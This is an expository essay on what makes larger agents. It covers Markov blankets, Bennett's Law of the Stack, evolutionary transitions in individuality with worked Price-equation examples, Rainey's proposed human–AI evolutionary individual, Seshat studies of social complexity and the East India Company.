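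### Does a boundary make an agent?

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), deny that a statistical boundary can show where an agent begins and ends. Markov blankets come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on networks of probabilities, where modellers use them to identify which variables they can ignore. If rain raises a river and the river floods a cellar, then anyone who knows the river's level can ignore the rain when predicting the flood. The river's level is the cellar's Markov blanket, but the cellar isn't an agent. The blanket would also change if the modeller added a leaking roof to the model, even though the cellar was the same.

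Bruineberg and colleagues call the modeller's tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed physical boundary of an agent a "Friston blanket". They accept that scientists can use Pearl blankets to reason about living things. But scientists would need further philosophical premises, which the success of the mathematics does not supply, to claim that an organism itself has a Friston blanket and performs inference inside it.

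Friston and his colleagues can reply that they never meant a blanket to be enough for agency. Their *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2023) sorts bounded systems into kinds, separating inert ones from active ones. Only what they call strange things, which can be described as inferring their own actions, appear to have agency. This rules out the cellar as an agent. It does not fully answer Bruineberg, because saying that a system "can be described as inferring" is still a claim about a description.

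Another reply is to accept the point and keep the theory as a tool. According to Waade and colleagues, researchers can use active inference to model behaviour without accepting Friston's wider principle about everything with a stable boundary. A tissue or a firm is then an agent if the model predicts its behaviour well, which is also Dennett's standard. This reply is better, but it means that researchers can't find agents just by looking for Markov blankets, and that the observer chooses the boundary.

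### The Law of the Stack

Levin and Friston both describe systems with control at many levels. The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, argues that this arrangement makes organisms better at adapting. He defines a system's intelligence by how little data and energy it needs to adapt, so a machine that performs well after extensive training may still score badly.

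Bennett compares systems by where they allow change. Most AI systems run on a stack of layers, from hardware through programming tools to a trained model. Engineers fix the lower layers before anyone uses the system, so only the top layer adapts. He likens this to an inflexible bureaucracy. In an organism, cells and tissues make their own adjustments while the whole animal adjusts too. Distributing work among parts is not enough to make them adapt this way. A model may run on many processors, but a processor removed from the system does not keep pursuing the model's task or any other.

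His theorem, the Law of the Stack, makes the comparison by counting. Each layer has a finite *vocabulary* of facts it can make true. A *statement* is a set of those facts that can hold together, and a *policy* is a statement the system commits to. The *completions* of a policy are all the statements that include it, and their number is the policy's *weakness*, so a weaker policy leaves more options open.

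For example, a repair shop worker might be able to test a device, replace a part and give a refund, in any combination. The policy "always test" has four completions: test only, test and replace, test and refund, or do all three. If the manager adds "always replace the part", only two completions remain.

Bennett assumes that the vocabulary of each layer consists of whatever the policy one layer down has left open. He also assumes that tasks become more specific further up, and that at least one correct policy exists at the upper layer. The theorem is then

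ε + |O| ≤ 2^|Ext(π)|

where Ext(π) is the set of completions of the lower policy π, and |Ext(π)| is their number. On the left, |O| is the number of correct outputs at the upper layer. The utility ε is the number of completions that the weakest correct policy there has, minus |O|. The left side therefore adds up to the weakness of that upper policy.

The proof takes three steps. A lower policy with n completions gives the layer above at most n facts. Those facts can form at most 2ⁿ statements, since each fact is either in a statement or not. No policy can have more completions than there are statements. In the repair shop, "always test" allows up to 2⁴ = 16 statements at the next layer, and the stricter rule up to 2² = 4.

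The step from counting to adaptability depends on Bennett's earlier work. He argued that when two policies fit the past equally well, the weaker one is more likely to suit new situations. He also reported experiments in which a system that preferred weak policies outperformed one that preferred simple policies by 110 to 500 percent.

Bennett also claims that delegation is necessary for minimising free energy. If all futures in which the organism survives count as equally good, then minimising free energy means keeping as many of them open as possible. He derives a lower bound on free energy at the upper layer, equal to the base-2 logarithm of the number of these futures, minus |Ext(π)|. But he defines the futures as statements in the upper layer's own language, so there can be at most 2^|Ext(π)| of them, and the bound is never above zero. Free energy in this setting is never negative anyway,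 so the result as stated rules nothing out.

### Large agents whose parts have little discretion

Bennett's view implies that a firm or state will adapt poorly if it dictates every action of its parts. He illustrates this with Nordbat 2, a peacekeeping force in Bosnia in the early 1990s whose commanders gave units a purpose and let them decide how to achieve it. By his account, it did substantially better than Dutch forces in the same region that followed stricter rules. He offers the case as an aid to intuition, not as evidence.

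The theorem supports much less than this. It sets an upper limit on adaptability, and lowering that limit need not make a firm less adaptable. If a firm cuts its workers' options from 100 completions to 90, the limit falls from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2⁹⁰, which is still more than 10²⁷. A firm that had been using a tiny fraction of its possibilities may lose nothing. A high limit also doesn't ensure that a firm with plenty of discretion adapts well.

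The theorem also doesn't depend on who chooses among the open options. The repair shop keeps all four completions whether the worker decides case by case or the manager decides by telephone. Favouring the worker requires a further assumption, that she knows more about the device or can act sooner. Bennett cites the economist Friedrich Hayek, who made this argument against central planning. The worker's advantage shrinks if the manager gets the same information just as quickly. The theorem takes the lower policy as given at one moment, but a head office that can rewrite its rules overnight may recover options it had closed.

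The layers of a stack also differ from the parts of a whole. In Bennett's formal treatment, two cells and the organ they compose share one vocabulary, so they sit at the same layer and the theorem does not relate them. He uses a different argument for parts and wholes. Each part has a set of policies that work for it, and the group can act as one only if at least one policy is in every set. Suppose policies 1, 2 and 3 work for one department and policies 3 and 4 for another. If head office forbids the first department to use policy 3, both can still work separately, but they no longer have a policy in common. Bennett calls this analogous to cancer, in which cells stop serving the body and pursue their own goals.

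This argument bears more directly on large agents, since each new restriction can only shrink the overlap. But the parts may not choose a policy within the overlap. Without rules, the first department might choose policy 1 and the second policy 4, and a rule imposing policy 3 on both would coordinate them. Bennett accepts that constraints can be too loose as well as too tight, and recommends the weakest ones that still produce the behaviour the designer wants.

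No one has yet measured how weak that is in practice. Bennett proposes simulations in which a single setting determines what share of decisions members make locally rather than through a central coordinator. The experimenter would then change the environment abruptly and record how quickly the group adapts, how much energy it uses and whether it stays together.

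## How evolution makes larger individuals out of smaller ones

Bennett's proposed simulations would begin with members that already belong to a group. The cells of an animal descend from cells that once lived and reproduced alone, so biologists have to explain how such groups arose. They call the process an *evolutionary transition in individuality*. After a transition, units that could previously reproduce on their own do so only within a larger individual (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023, *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*). An individual in this sense is anything that natural selection can act on as a whole, whether or not it passes the working test for an agent.

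The standard examples run from genes to insect colonies. Genes that had copied themselves separately joined into chromosomes, where they are copied together. Two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, merged into the first eukaryotic cell, the complex kind that makes up animals and plants. These cells later formed multicellular organisms, some of which, such as honeybees and termites, formed colonies where only a few members reproduce. Selection can still act on the lower levels. In cancer, for example, a mutated cell ignores the body's signals to stop dividing and, for a while, leaves more descendants than its neighbours.

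In *fraternal* transitions, relatives stay together, as the cells of a body do, while in *egalitarian* transitions, unlike partners join, as the archaeon and the bacterium did. Rainey (2023) explains in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that the two kinds face different obstacles. The cells of a body are nearly identical, so a new body will easily resemble its parent, but the cells need a way to reproduce as a group. Unlike partners can each reproduce already, but heredity is difficult because the descendants of two particular partners have to end up together again.

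### How a group starts to reproduce

Natural selection requires individuals that vary, reproduce at different rates and have offspring that resemble them. A group must have these properties before selection can act on it as a unit. This creates a puzzle, because reproduction by a whole group is complicated, and biologists normally explain complicated traits by selection. Selection among groups cannot explain group reproduction if it cannot begin until groups reproduce.

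Rainey answers that the surroundings can supply what the groups lack, which he calls *ecological scaffolding*. He describes a pond where bacteria have used up most of the oxygen below the surface. A cell can stay at the surface only by sticking to a reed, where its descendants grow into a mat. The reeds stand too far apart for the mats to merge, so the mats can differ from one another. A mat eventually becomes too heavy and sinks. Cells from another mat may then settle on the empty reed, and the new mat will resemble the one they came from.

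The cells cannot form a multicellular organism, but their mats now vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. A cell type that grows fast and builds a flimsy mat will outcompete the other cells on its reed, then sink when the mat does. Cells that grow more slowly because they make glue may leave more descendants in the long run. In time the mats may evolve ways to reproduce without the reeds, such as a life cycle in which some cells hold the mat together and others disperse.

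The pond is a thought experiment, but researchers have seen life cycles like this evolve in laboratory bacteria. In some experiments, mutants that exploited the group also helped it reproduce by founding new groups.

### Selection between groups and within them

The glue-making cells illustrate a conflict between two levels of selection. The *Price equation* separates the effects of the two levels. *The Price Equation Program* gives this form for groups:

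Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(w Δp)

Here p is the share of cooperators in a group, and Δp̄ is the change in their share of the whole population. A group's relative fitness, w, is its growth divided by the average group's growth. The covariance, Cov(w, p), is positive if groups with more cooperators grow more, so it measures selection between groups. Δp is the change in the cooperators' share within a group, and E is the average over all groups. The last term therefore measures selection within groups.

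Suppose there are two groups of 100 members. Each member leaves two offspring, plus five times the share of cooperators in its group, and then dies. A member that cooperates leaves one fewer offspring than this.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 5 | 2 | |
| Offspring per non-cooperator | 6 | 3 | |
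| Cooperators afterwards | 400 of 520 (76.9%) | 40 of 280 (14.3%) | 440 of 800 (55%) |

Cooperators' share falls within each group, but their overall share rises from 50 to 55 percent because the group with more of them grows much more. *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* identifies this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and notes that researchers have studied it in microbes.

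The equation gives the same answer. Group A grows 1.3 times as much as the average group and group B 0.7 times as much, so each group's fitness differs from the average by 0.3. Each group's share of cooperators also differs from the average by 0.3, in the same direction as its fitness, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Within the groups, the changes in the share of cooperators, weighted by fitness, are 1.3 × (−0.031) and 0.7 × (−0.057), which both come to −0.04. The total is 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05.

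Cooperators gain only if the groups differ enough. With 70 cooperators in one group and 30 in the other, their overall share would fall to just under 49 percent. The groups also have to keep re-forming. If the same two groups continued, the share of cooperators would keep falling in both until they were rare. The new groups must also differ from each other. If everyone mixed and then formed two groups with 55 percent cooperators each, selection between groups would have no difference to act on, and the share would fall to 49 percent in the next round.

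Cooperators do best when each group grows from a single founder. One group would then consist entirely of cooperators and the other would have none. The term for selection within groups would be zero, and the cooperators' share would rise from 50 to 75 percent.

Biologists can describe the same change as selection for helping relatives. *Price's equation made clear* derives Hamilton's rule, which says that a helpful trait spreads if br > c, where b is the benefit to others, c is the loss to the helper and r is their relatedness. In the example, b is 5, c is 1, and r is the share of all the variation that lies between the groups. When the groups have 80 and 20 cooperators, r is 0.36 and br is 1.8, so cooperation spreads, but when they have 70 and 30, r is 0.16 and br is only 0.8, so it doesn't spread.

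A positive covariance does not prove that selection is acting on groups. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026), a review of 94 studies, emphasises that the terms of the equation don't by themselves identify the level at which selection acts. Suppose that fast growers always leave three offspring and slow growers one, whatever group they are in. If one group has 80 fast growers and the other has 20, the covariance is 0.09, the same as for the cooperators, even though no member affects another.

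Martins and Nomura also distinguish models in which groups are only surroundings that affect their members' success from models in which the groups themselves persist or reproduce. The cooperators' groups could be of the first kind. An evolutionary transition requires groups that leave descendant groups, as the mats on the reeds do.

### Keeping conflict in check

A group that reproduces can still break up if its members benefit from doing things that harm the group. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, divides a transition into the group's formation, its maintenance and its transformation into a more complex individual, and argues that conflict can matter at every stage. Each standard example of a transition has its own conflicts and ways of limiting them.

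| Larger individual | Kind of transition | A conflict inside it | What limits the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of genes | Egalitarian | Some genes make extra copies of themselves | Other genes suppress them |
| Eukaryotic cell | Egalitarian | Genes in the mitochondria and the nucleus can have different interests | Offspring get mitochondria from one parent only |
| Multicellular organism | Fraternal | Mutant cells multiply and cause cancer | Each body starts from a single cell |
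| Insect colony | Fraternal | Workers lay their own eggs | Workers stop one another from reproducing |

When a body grows from one cell, its cells are genetically identical, so a cell that helps the others reproduce passes on its genes as effectively as if it had reproduced itself. In some species, such as slime moulds, separate cells instead gather to form a body. According to *Multicellular group formation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, gathering has never led to an organism whose cells can't live alone. All organisms of that kind develop from cells that stay together after dividing.

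Insect colonies show a similar pattern. *Multicellularity in animals* reports that colonies with sterile workers evolved only where a queen mated with a single male for life. Ignoring the complications of how ants and bees determine sex, a daughter is then as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring (r = 1/2 in both cases). She passes on more of her genes by helping her mother if her help produces more than one extra sibling for each offspring she gives up. If the extra siblings had a different father from hers, r would be 1/4, and she would need to add more than two siblings for each offspring.

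Jacobus Boomsma, a biologist who studies social insects, concludes from this equality that conflict played almost no part in the origin of bodies or of insect colonies. Bourke agrees about bodies but not about colonies. He thinks a colony's daughters would have been in conflict over who should replace the founding queen, because each would be related by one half to her own offspring but by only a quarter to a sister's. Identical cells have no such conflict, because each is as closely related to a sister cell's offspring as to its own.

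### Red and green bacteria

Partners of different kinds can't rely on close relatedness, so something else has to link their reproduction. Rainey reports an experiment in which researchers created that link themselves. They used two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that were identical except that one carried a gene for a red fluorescent protein and the other a gene for a green one. They filled 60 wells of a plate with equal numbers of each strain, so the community in every well looked yellow.

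Every 48 hours, the researchers chose 30 of the 60 communities to reproduce and discarded the rest. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen community and put each sample into a fresh well, which restored the total to 60. In one version of the experiment they chose the communities closest to an even mixture, and in the other they chose at random. Each version ran for 35 cycles, or 70 days.

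Green cells grew slightly faster than red ones, and they took over every community when the researchers selected communities at random. When the researchers selected by colour instead, mixed communities persisted, because selection between communities outweighed the green cells' advantage within them.

The comparison is clean because both versions used the same cells and sampling. But the researchers defined success, moved the cells and killed the losing communities, and neither strain had to benefit from the other's presence. The communities also had little heredity of their own at first, because only the size of a sample kept its mix of strains close to that of the community it came from. A sample of 100 cells from an even mixture will typically miss the even split by about five percentage points, and green's faster growth then widens the error.

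Rainey expects continued selection to improve heredity. If one in ten offspring communities closely resembles its parent, a mutation that made red cells interact more with green ones might raise this to one in two, and communities with the mutation would soon replace the rest. In simulations he cites, cells evolved responses to one another's density that corrected chance imbalances, and the communities kept passing down their colour after the modellers removed the scaffold. The bacterial experiment shows that imposed selection can preserve a partnership, but the evidence that a partnership can then sustain itself comes mostly from these simulations.

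### The proposal of a human–AI individual

Rainey thinks that humans are very unlikely to form anything like a bee colony. A government would have to assign people to groups, forbid them to have children with outsiders and split successful groups in two, and people would have strong reasons to break the rules. Nor does the fact that people depend on one another make a society an individual in this sense, since, as *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* points out, an interdependent society need not reproduce. Rainey considers an egalitarian transition between humans and AI much easier. His argument has five steps:

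1. A person's use of an AI device affects how many children that person has. Software already influences health, travel and the choice of a partner.
2. Devices come to differ because each one learns from its user, who in turn responds to it.
3. Each child receives a device, and someone copies onto it the algorithms that a parent's use has shaped. Devices do not reproduce by themselves, so a law or custom has to ensure that this happens.
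4. Pairs consisting of a person and a device then vary, reproduce and resemble their parent pairs, so natural selection acts on the pairs.
5. Selection favours pairs that work well together. People become more dependent on their devices, until the arrangement no longer needs the law.

Parents already do something like the third step when they hand down a phone with their own apps and subscriptions on it. Rainey would expect copying from only one parent to work best, as it does for mitochondria. If mitochondria came from both parents, harmful ones could spread by outcompeting the others inside the child. Algorithms from two parents might similarly compete for a child's attention, and the more absorbing one could win even if it was worse for the child.

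One objection is that the argument would also apply to hammers, which affect their owners' success and pass from parent to child. Rainey accepts the similarity but replies that a hammer can't learn from its user or prompt the user to act, so he expects people and AI to become dependent on each other much faster. He also worries that a state or religious group could serve its own aims by altering what parents pass on.

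### Do people and devices inherit each other?

The step from inheritance to selection on pairs is sound, though the earlier steps are weaker. Natural selection requires offspring to resemble their parents, and the resemblance can come through DNA or a copied file.

Selection can act on pairs only if differences between devices cause differences in the number of children. If every phone reduces family size by the same amount, no pair has an advantage. Much of a language model's behavior also comes from its developer's training and is the same for all customers. A parent could pass on settings, records and perhaps some further training, but the developer can change the rest for everyone at once.

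Such changes could easily overwhelm selection. Suppose that half of all families use a setting that gives them 10 percent more children, and that every child inherits the family's setting. After one generation, the share of families using it would rise from 50 to about 52 percent. But if software updates also switched the setting off each year in 5 percent of the devices still using it, the share would fall to about 11 percent after 30 years.

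The partners would also need to depend on each other for reproduction. A mitochondrion in a woman's body leaves descendants only through her children. But a software company can earn as much from people without children as from parents, and a product can spread from friend to friend. Software may therefore do best by keeping users interested, even if that means users have fewer children. Rainey's law would ensure that copies pass from parent to child, but it would not stop them from spreading in other ways, which could be far more common.

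The length of human generations is another obstacle. The bacterial communities went through 35 rounds of selection in 70 days, while 35 human generations take about 1,000 years. Even with perfect inheritance, the setting that gives families 10 percent more children would take about 48 generations, or more than 1,400 years, to spread from 1 percent of families to half of them. Today's devices, companies and laws are unlikely to last that long.

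*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models how human and AI populations evolve together. It generally assumes that AI behaviour has already adjusted to whatever grows best under current conditions, but acknowledges that this adjustment can take several human generations and that the delay may affect the outcome when the abundance of AI and people's responses to it are also changing.

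Rainey's reply to the hammer objection suggests that AI could speed up this process by learning in real time. But however quickly a pair learns within one lifetime, selection on pairs still takes human generations. Rapid learning may even make inheritance less important. If a new device can adapt to a child within weeks, inheriting a parent's device gives the child little advantage.

These objections don't rule out the proposal. A law could ban updates from outside the family and allow people to copy a device only for a child. But the law would have to stay in force for centuries, and parents would have a reason to evade it as soon as shops sold better devices. Rainey dismisses bee-like human groups partly because people would break rules that required sacrifice. The same concern applies here, although copying a device is a much smaller sacrifice for a parent than giving up children.

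### Other routes, including firms

Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) describes inherited devices as one of three routes to a larger individual. In an autogenic transition, a lineage produces the new component itself instead of merging with an outsider. A transition involving AI would be autogenic because humans make AI. Transmissible cancers are a partial precedent because they show that a lineage can produce another from within. One tumour that spreads between dogs began as the cells of a single dog and became a separate lineage that has survived for many generations. But the tumour is a parasite on dogs and has not combined with them into a larger individual.

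In another route, large AI systems persist without reproducing. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* places today's language models roughly here, since developers retrain and update them instead of letting them leave offspring. Rainey and Michael Hochberg had earlier imagined a system in which humans would provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the information hub, as summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). Such a system could change which people have the most children, but it would not create a line of descent in which human–AI combinations produce more combinations. If a single system served everyone, there would also be no rival systems for selection to act on.

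In the remaining route, AI systems already reproduce and vary when they form partnerships with people. This route most closely resembles the origin of the eukaryotic cell, and it would bring the same kind of conflict, because AI lineages able to reproduce without people could evolve interests of their own.

Firms might be a faster way to get inherited combinations. They vary and compete, but they don't normally leave offspring that resemble them. If a firm put its routines, knowledge, training methods and decision-making structure into AI software, its owners could copy the software, hire new people and start a similar firm. Schönfeldt also looks to organisations in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, because it remains unclear how else humans and replicating AI lineages could undergo such a transition.

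This avoids the wait for human generations, because owners could copy a firm whenever they had the money and staff. Only the software and routines would have a continuous lineage, since the new firm's employees need not be descended from the old firm's. People would be more like recruits from the firm's surroundings than partners that reproduce with it. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* predicts that such firms will select and keep people who comply with the AI's routines, and warns that humans could become as subordinate in a composite as mitochondria are in a cell. A rival could also buy the same software or imitate a successful routine, so two firms could resemble each other without sharing a parent firm.

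Nobody has yet reported a population of firms that reproduces in this way. Researchers could test the idea by tracing each firm's software back to the firm it came from, and measuring whether a firm resembles its parent more than it resembles unrelated firms of the same age in the same industry. They would also need to show that the inherited differences affect how many new firms each firm produces. Profit alone would not show this, since a profitable firm may grow larger without ever producing new firms.

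### An evolutionary individual need not have one mind

Even if a person and an AI became a unit of selection, they might still think separately. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) argues that a new evolutionary individual need not be a cognitive individual, which maintains and revises its representations of the world as one system. It also argues that people and AI could become more cognitively integrated without becoming a unit of selection.

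Shi distinguishes five levels of integration, from using AI as a tool for one task to sharing a system of representations with it. At the highest level, a person and an AI would jointly maintain a memory of an event over time, use it in different kinds of thinking and correct it in light of the person's goals. A navigation app falls well short of this, even if its user depends on it to get around. An AI assistant that stores years of conversations may fall short too, because its records don't necessarily become part of how the user remembers those years. Shi thinks no current system has been shown to reach the highest level.

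Researchers could test the theory by checking whether a person's recollection changes the AI's record, and whether what the AI retrieves changes how the person later remembers or reasons. They would then have to distinguish shared memory from dependence, since someone who accepts whatever an assistant says is influenced by it without sharing a memory with it. Shi acknowledges that treating shared representations as the criterion is a theoretical choice.

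The working test for agency is less demanding. Samsung passes it fairly well without leaving offspring firms or having a single memory. The communities of red and green bacteria were units of selection, but ascribing to them the goal of staying yellow would not have helped to predict their colour, because the growth rates and the researchers' rule for discarding communities were enough to predict it. The simulated communities that evolved to correct imbalances are better candidates for agency. If someone added extra red cells to one of them and the mixture became even again, an observer who had ascribed the goal of staying yellow to the community would have predicted the recovery without knowing how the cells brought it about.

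## How the scale of human collective action has changed

Human societies have grown without an experimenter selecting for size. Twenty thousand years ago, people lived in bands of a few dozen. Today, the two largest states each have more than 1.4 billion people. If this growth is a trend with a known cause, it is some evidence about how large agents will become. However, long-run studies mostly measure population and territory rather than control.

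### The largest society at each date

In *Human societal development*, Carmel (2023) uses archaeological and historical estimates to track the size of the largest *polity*, or independent political unit, over the last 12,000 years. He records when it first reached each new order of magnitude.

| Date | Largest society | People |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15,000 years ago | A tribe of several bands | Hundreds |
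| 15,000–12,000 years ago | Linked Natufian settlements in the Levant | A few thousand |
| From 5,800 years ago | The city-state of Uruk in Mesopotamia | About 90,000 at its peak, with its hinterland |
| 5,100 years ago | Egypt under its first king | About 0.9 million |
| 2,500 years ago | The Persian Empire | 17–35 million |
| By 1500 | China | Over 100 million |
| By 1982 | China | Over 1 billion |

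Specialisation increased too. Bands had perhaps two to four distinct roles, the first city-states had more than ten, and the Roman Empire had several hundred. A current list of US occupations has 5,412 entries. Carmel's remaining measure is *inseparability*, meaning that a small group cannot leave and survive without any other society. He thinks it became nearly complete with the first city-states, because no small group of townspeople had all the skills it needed. But he admits there are no data on how often groups broke away in the distant past, so he infers this date largely from the evidence on specialisation.

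Carmel's population series has a built-in bias. It can never fall, because he deliberately ignores recessions and records only new highs. Even if the sizes of states rose and fell at random, some state would still break the record from time to time. The unit also changes. The Natufian figure is for a network of 10 to 30 settlements that traded with each other and built in similar ways, while the later figures are for places with one ruler. Counting trading networks throughout would mean comparing the Natufians with today's world economy, which Carmel mentions as an alternative.

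Much of the later growth happened because the world's population grew. The world had roughly 450 million people in 1500 and 4.6 billion in 1982, and China had a little over a fifth of them at both dates. India, now the largest state, has less than a fifth. The largest polity's membership has grown tenfold in five centuries without becoming a larger share of the world's population.

### One dimension of complexity

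*Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018) is a broader study that avoids some of these problems by including declines and sampling many regions. Its data come from Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological information. The researchers chose three places in each of ten world regions, one where centralised societies appeared early, one late and one in between. For each place, they described the polity that controlled it at every century mark, starting as early as 9600 BCE and ending by 1900, which gave them 414 polities.

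The researchers coded 51 variables and combined them into nine characteristics. Three concern size (population, territory and the population of the largest town), and a fourth is the number of levels in the hierarchy. The rest cover government, infrastructure, writing, specialised texts and money. The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the measurements that captures the most variation between societies. A single sum captured about 77 percent of the variation, and all nine characteristics contributed to it about equally. The researchers had expected to need two, one for scale and one for everything else.

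To check whether the pattern was limited to a few regions, the researchers set aside one region's polities at a time, fitted a model to the rest, and used it to predict each of the nine characteristics of the excluded polities from the other eight. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The typical score was 0.91 for North America but only 0.08 for Southeast Asia, which had just eight polities to predict. Over all regions, the model predicted population best (0.84) and money and government worst (0.53 each).

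Turchin and colleagues interpret the single dimension as a measure of the roles, institutions and technologies that let large numbers of people act in a politically unified way. If they are right, it measures something close to the capacity for group agency, but not how much any polity controlled. The database would record a state's judges, roads and written law even if its provinces ignored the state.

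The trajectories mostly rise, but with long periods of little change, sudden jumps and some steep falls. Some collapses do not appear, because a large neighbour immediately took over the area. A society can also shrink without losing what made its size possible. Italy had writing and coins before Rome expanded and kept them after Rome fell. Keeping such tools may help large states re-form. *The two types of society* (Miranda and Freeman, 2020) reanalysed 271 societies from a version of the same database and found two broad types containing five smaller clusters. A society may therefore be more likely to jump from one type to the other than to grow steadily.

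### What made polities larger

Size and government could be correlated because large populations need officials, because officials make expansion possible, or because something else causes both. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these possibilities in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*. They tested 17 possible causes in more than 100,000 combinations to see which conditions in one century helped predict a polity's scale, hierarchy and government in the next, after accounting for the existing level of each.

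Agriculture and war consistently affected all three outcomes. Agriculture was measured by its productivity and by how long people had practised it, and war by the variety and sophistication of military technology. The evidence was strongest for the joint spread of cavalry and iron. Scholars have also proposed irrigation, markets, class divisions and belief in punishing gods as causes, but these received no consistent support.

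*Rise of the war machines*, another study based on Seshat, finds that a polity's size and government played no major part in the evolution of military technology. This is evidence against the idea that large states simply invent better weapons. The result of the 2022 test still depends on how well its proxies represent each theory. For example, a yes-or-no entry for whether markets existed may be too crude to detect the effects of trade.

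Because many later studies use the same data, they provide less independent confirmation. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of the field, counts eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, and six of them use the Seshat database. A mistake in how Seshat codes early states could affect most of them.

### Two dates for a world state

Some scholars have extended such trends into the future. In 1978 the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the world had about 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BCE, most of them villages. By his time there were fewer than 200 states. Extrapolating this decline, he projected a single world state around 2300. The political scientist Rein Taagepera instead measured the land area of large states over about five thousand years, and in 1997 he projected a single world state at roughly 3800.

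Predictions of when only one unit will remain differ by 1,500 years, largely because they depend on the curve used to project the decline. If the number of units fell from 600,000 to 200 over 3,000 years at a constant rate, it halved about every 260 years. At that rate, going from 200 to one would take nearly eight more halvings, or about 2,000 years, which gives a date of around 4000. The number would reach one by 2300 only if the decline kept speeding up.

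The number of early villages is also very uncertain, but this affects the projected date less than one might expect. If there were only 300,000 units in 1000 BCE, the constant rate would give a date about 200 years later. The date depends far more on what happens to the last 200 states, and the number of states has recently been rising.

The United Nations had 51 members when it was founded in 1945 and has 193 now. Some of the new members were old states joining late, such as Switzerland in 2002, but most of the increase came from the end of colonial empires and the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. The British Empire covered about a quarter of the world's land around 1920. Russia, the largest state today, covers about half as much land as the empire did. The population of the most populous polity kept growing over the same period, and the current record holder, India, was part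 of the British Empire until 1947.

| Series | What it measures | Change since 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Carmel's largest polity | Members | Still growing |
| Carmel's count of occupations | How far members specialise | Probably still growing |
| Seshat's single dimension | Members, territory and the means of coordination | Not covered |
| Taagepera's land areas | Reach in space | Largest polity smaller than in 1920 |
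| Carneiro's independent units | None of the three directly; fewer units means more members in each, on average | Number of states has risen |

None of these series measures control. Territory is only a rough guide to a state's reach, because a state may have goals far outside its borders or be unable to pursue its goals inside them. Carneiro's count also treats all independent states alike, so a member of the European Union, which must follow common rules on trade and competition, counts as one unit, just like a state that belongs to no such union.

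International bodies and multinational firms also do not fit the series, because they add agents above or beside the state without reducing the number of states. The European Union has 27 member states, which keep their own armies and most of their own taxes, and one member left in 2020. A multinational firm has staff in many states and is subject to different laws in each. A world with strong international bodies and 193 states looks more like states nested within larger agents than like the last stage before a single state.

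### Farming: larger villages, and later a harder exit

The effect on smaller agents has to be traced case by case. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* reports that people took up farming independently in about a dozen regions, so the transition to farming is the best-replicated one in the human record. The Levant and Mesopotamia provide the longest sequence.

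Before farming, people often moved between bands of the same tribe, and a few could leave to start another band. Most members could also do most tasks. Both gave individuals considerable power against any band that treated them badly. However, larger foraging societies with marked inequality also existed in places with plenty of food.

Farming made the village an agent capable of much larger projects. The people of Jericho built a massive tower and walls more than 10,000 years ago, and Çatalhöyük in Anatolia later had at least 3,500 inhabitants. But Carmel finds no sign that specialisation increased in these settlements, and thinks a small group of farmers could still, at some risk, leave and found an independent society. Households seem to have lost rather little agency at first. Bands probably lost the most, since a group that depends on fields and stored grain can't easily split up and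 move.

Individuals lost more with the rise of city-states such as Uruk, some 4,500 years after Jericho's tower. A potter or weaver now depended on farmers, merchants and soldiers and could not leave and live alone. With fewer alternatives, such people came under the control of the city and its rulers. Carmel associates this dependence with a shift from egalitarian to coercive societies. Wealth inequality also rose in most societies as they came to depend more on food production.

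Scholars dispute whether cities had to work this way. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* recounts David Graeber and David Wengrow's argument that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, managed sophisticated social systems with less control from above. Both sides therefore use Mesopotamia as an example. In either account, specialised workers fairly clearly depended on others, but they could have depended on fellow citizens without being subject to a king. Archaeologists can identify workshops much more easily than they can determine who was in charge.

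According to Carmel and colleagues' introduction to a set of papers on human transitions, the economist Lisi Krall attributes the same change to the dynamics of the economic system rather than to a ruler, and asks whether culture is strong enough to control this "economic superorganism". If she is right, some of the control that people lost did not pass to any agent. For example, farmers who needed a larger harvest to feed more children, and more children to bring in the harvest, could end up working harder without anyone having planned it.

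### A company that became a government

The East India Company grew faster, and historians know much more about who gave the orders. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 with a monopoly on English trade with Asia. In 1757 its troops under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the province's taxes. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 men, most of them Indian.

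The company gained agency at the expense of Bengal's rulers, who lost first their army and then their revenue. Weavers also lost agency, because the company's agents used their new power to force the weavers to sell to the company at prices it set. Counting the company's members would give a confusing picture of its scale, because it had few employees for its size but governed tens of millions of people. Those people had no part in its decisions and were hardly parts of the company in the way that its clerks were.

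Control also shifted within the company, from the directors in London to officers in India. A letter from Calcutta to London took about six months, so officers started wars and signed treaties before the directors could object. Many officers traded on their own account and came home rich. An observer who assumed the company's only goal was to pay dividends would have predicted its behaviour poorly, because its conquests enriched its officers while debt nearly ruined the company in 1772.

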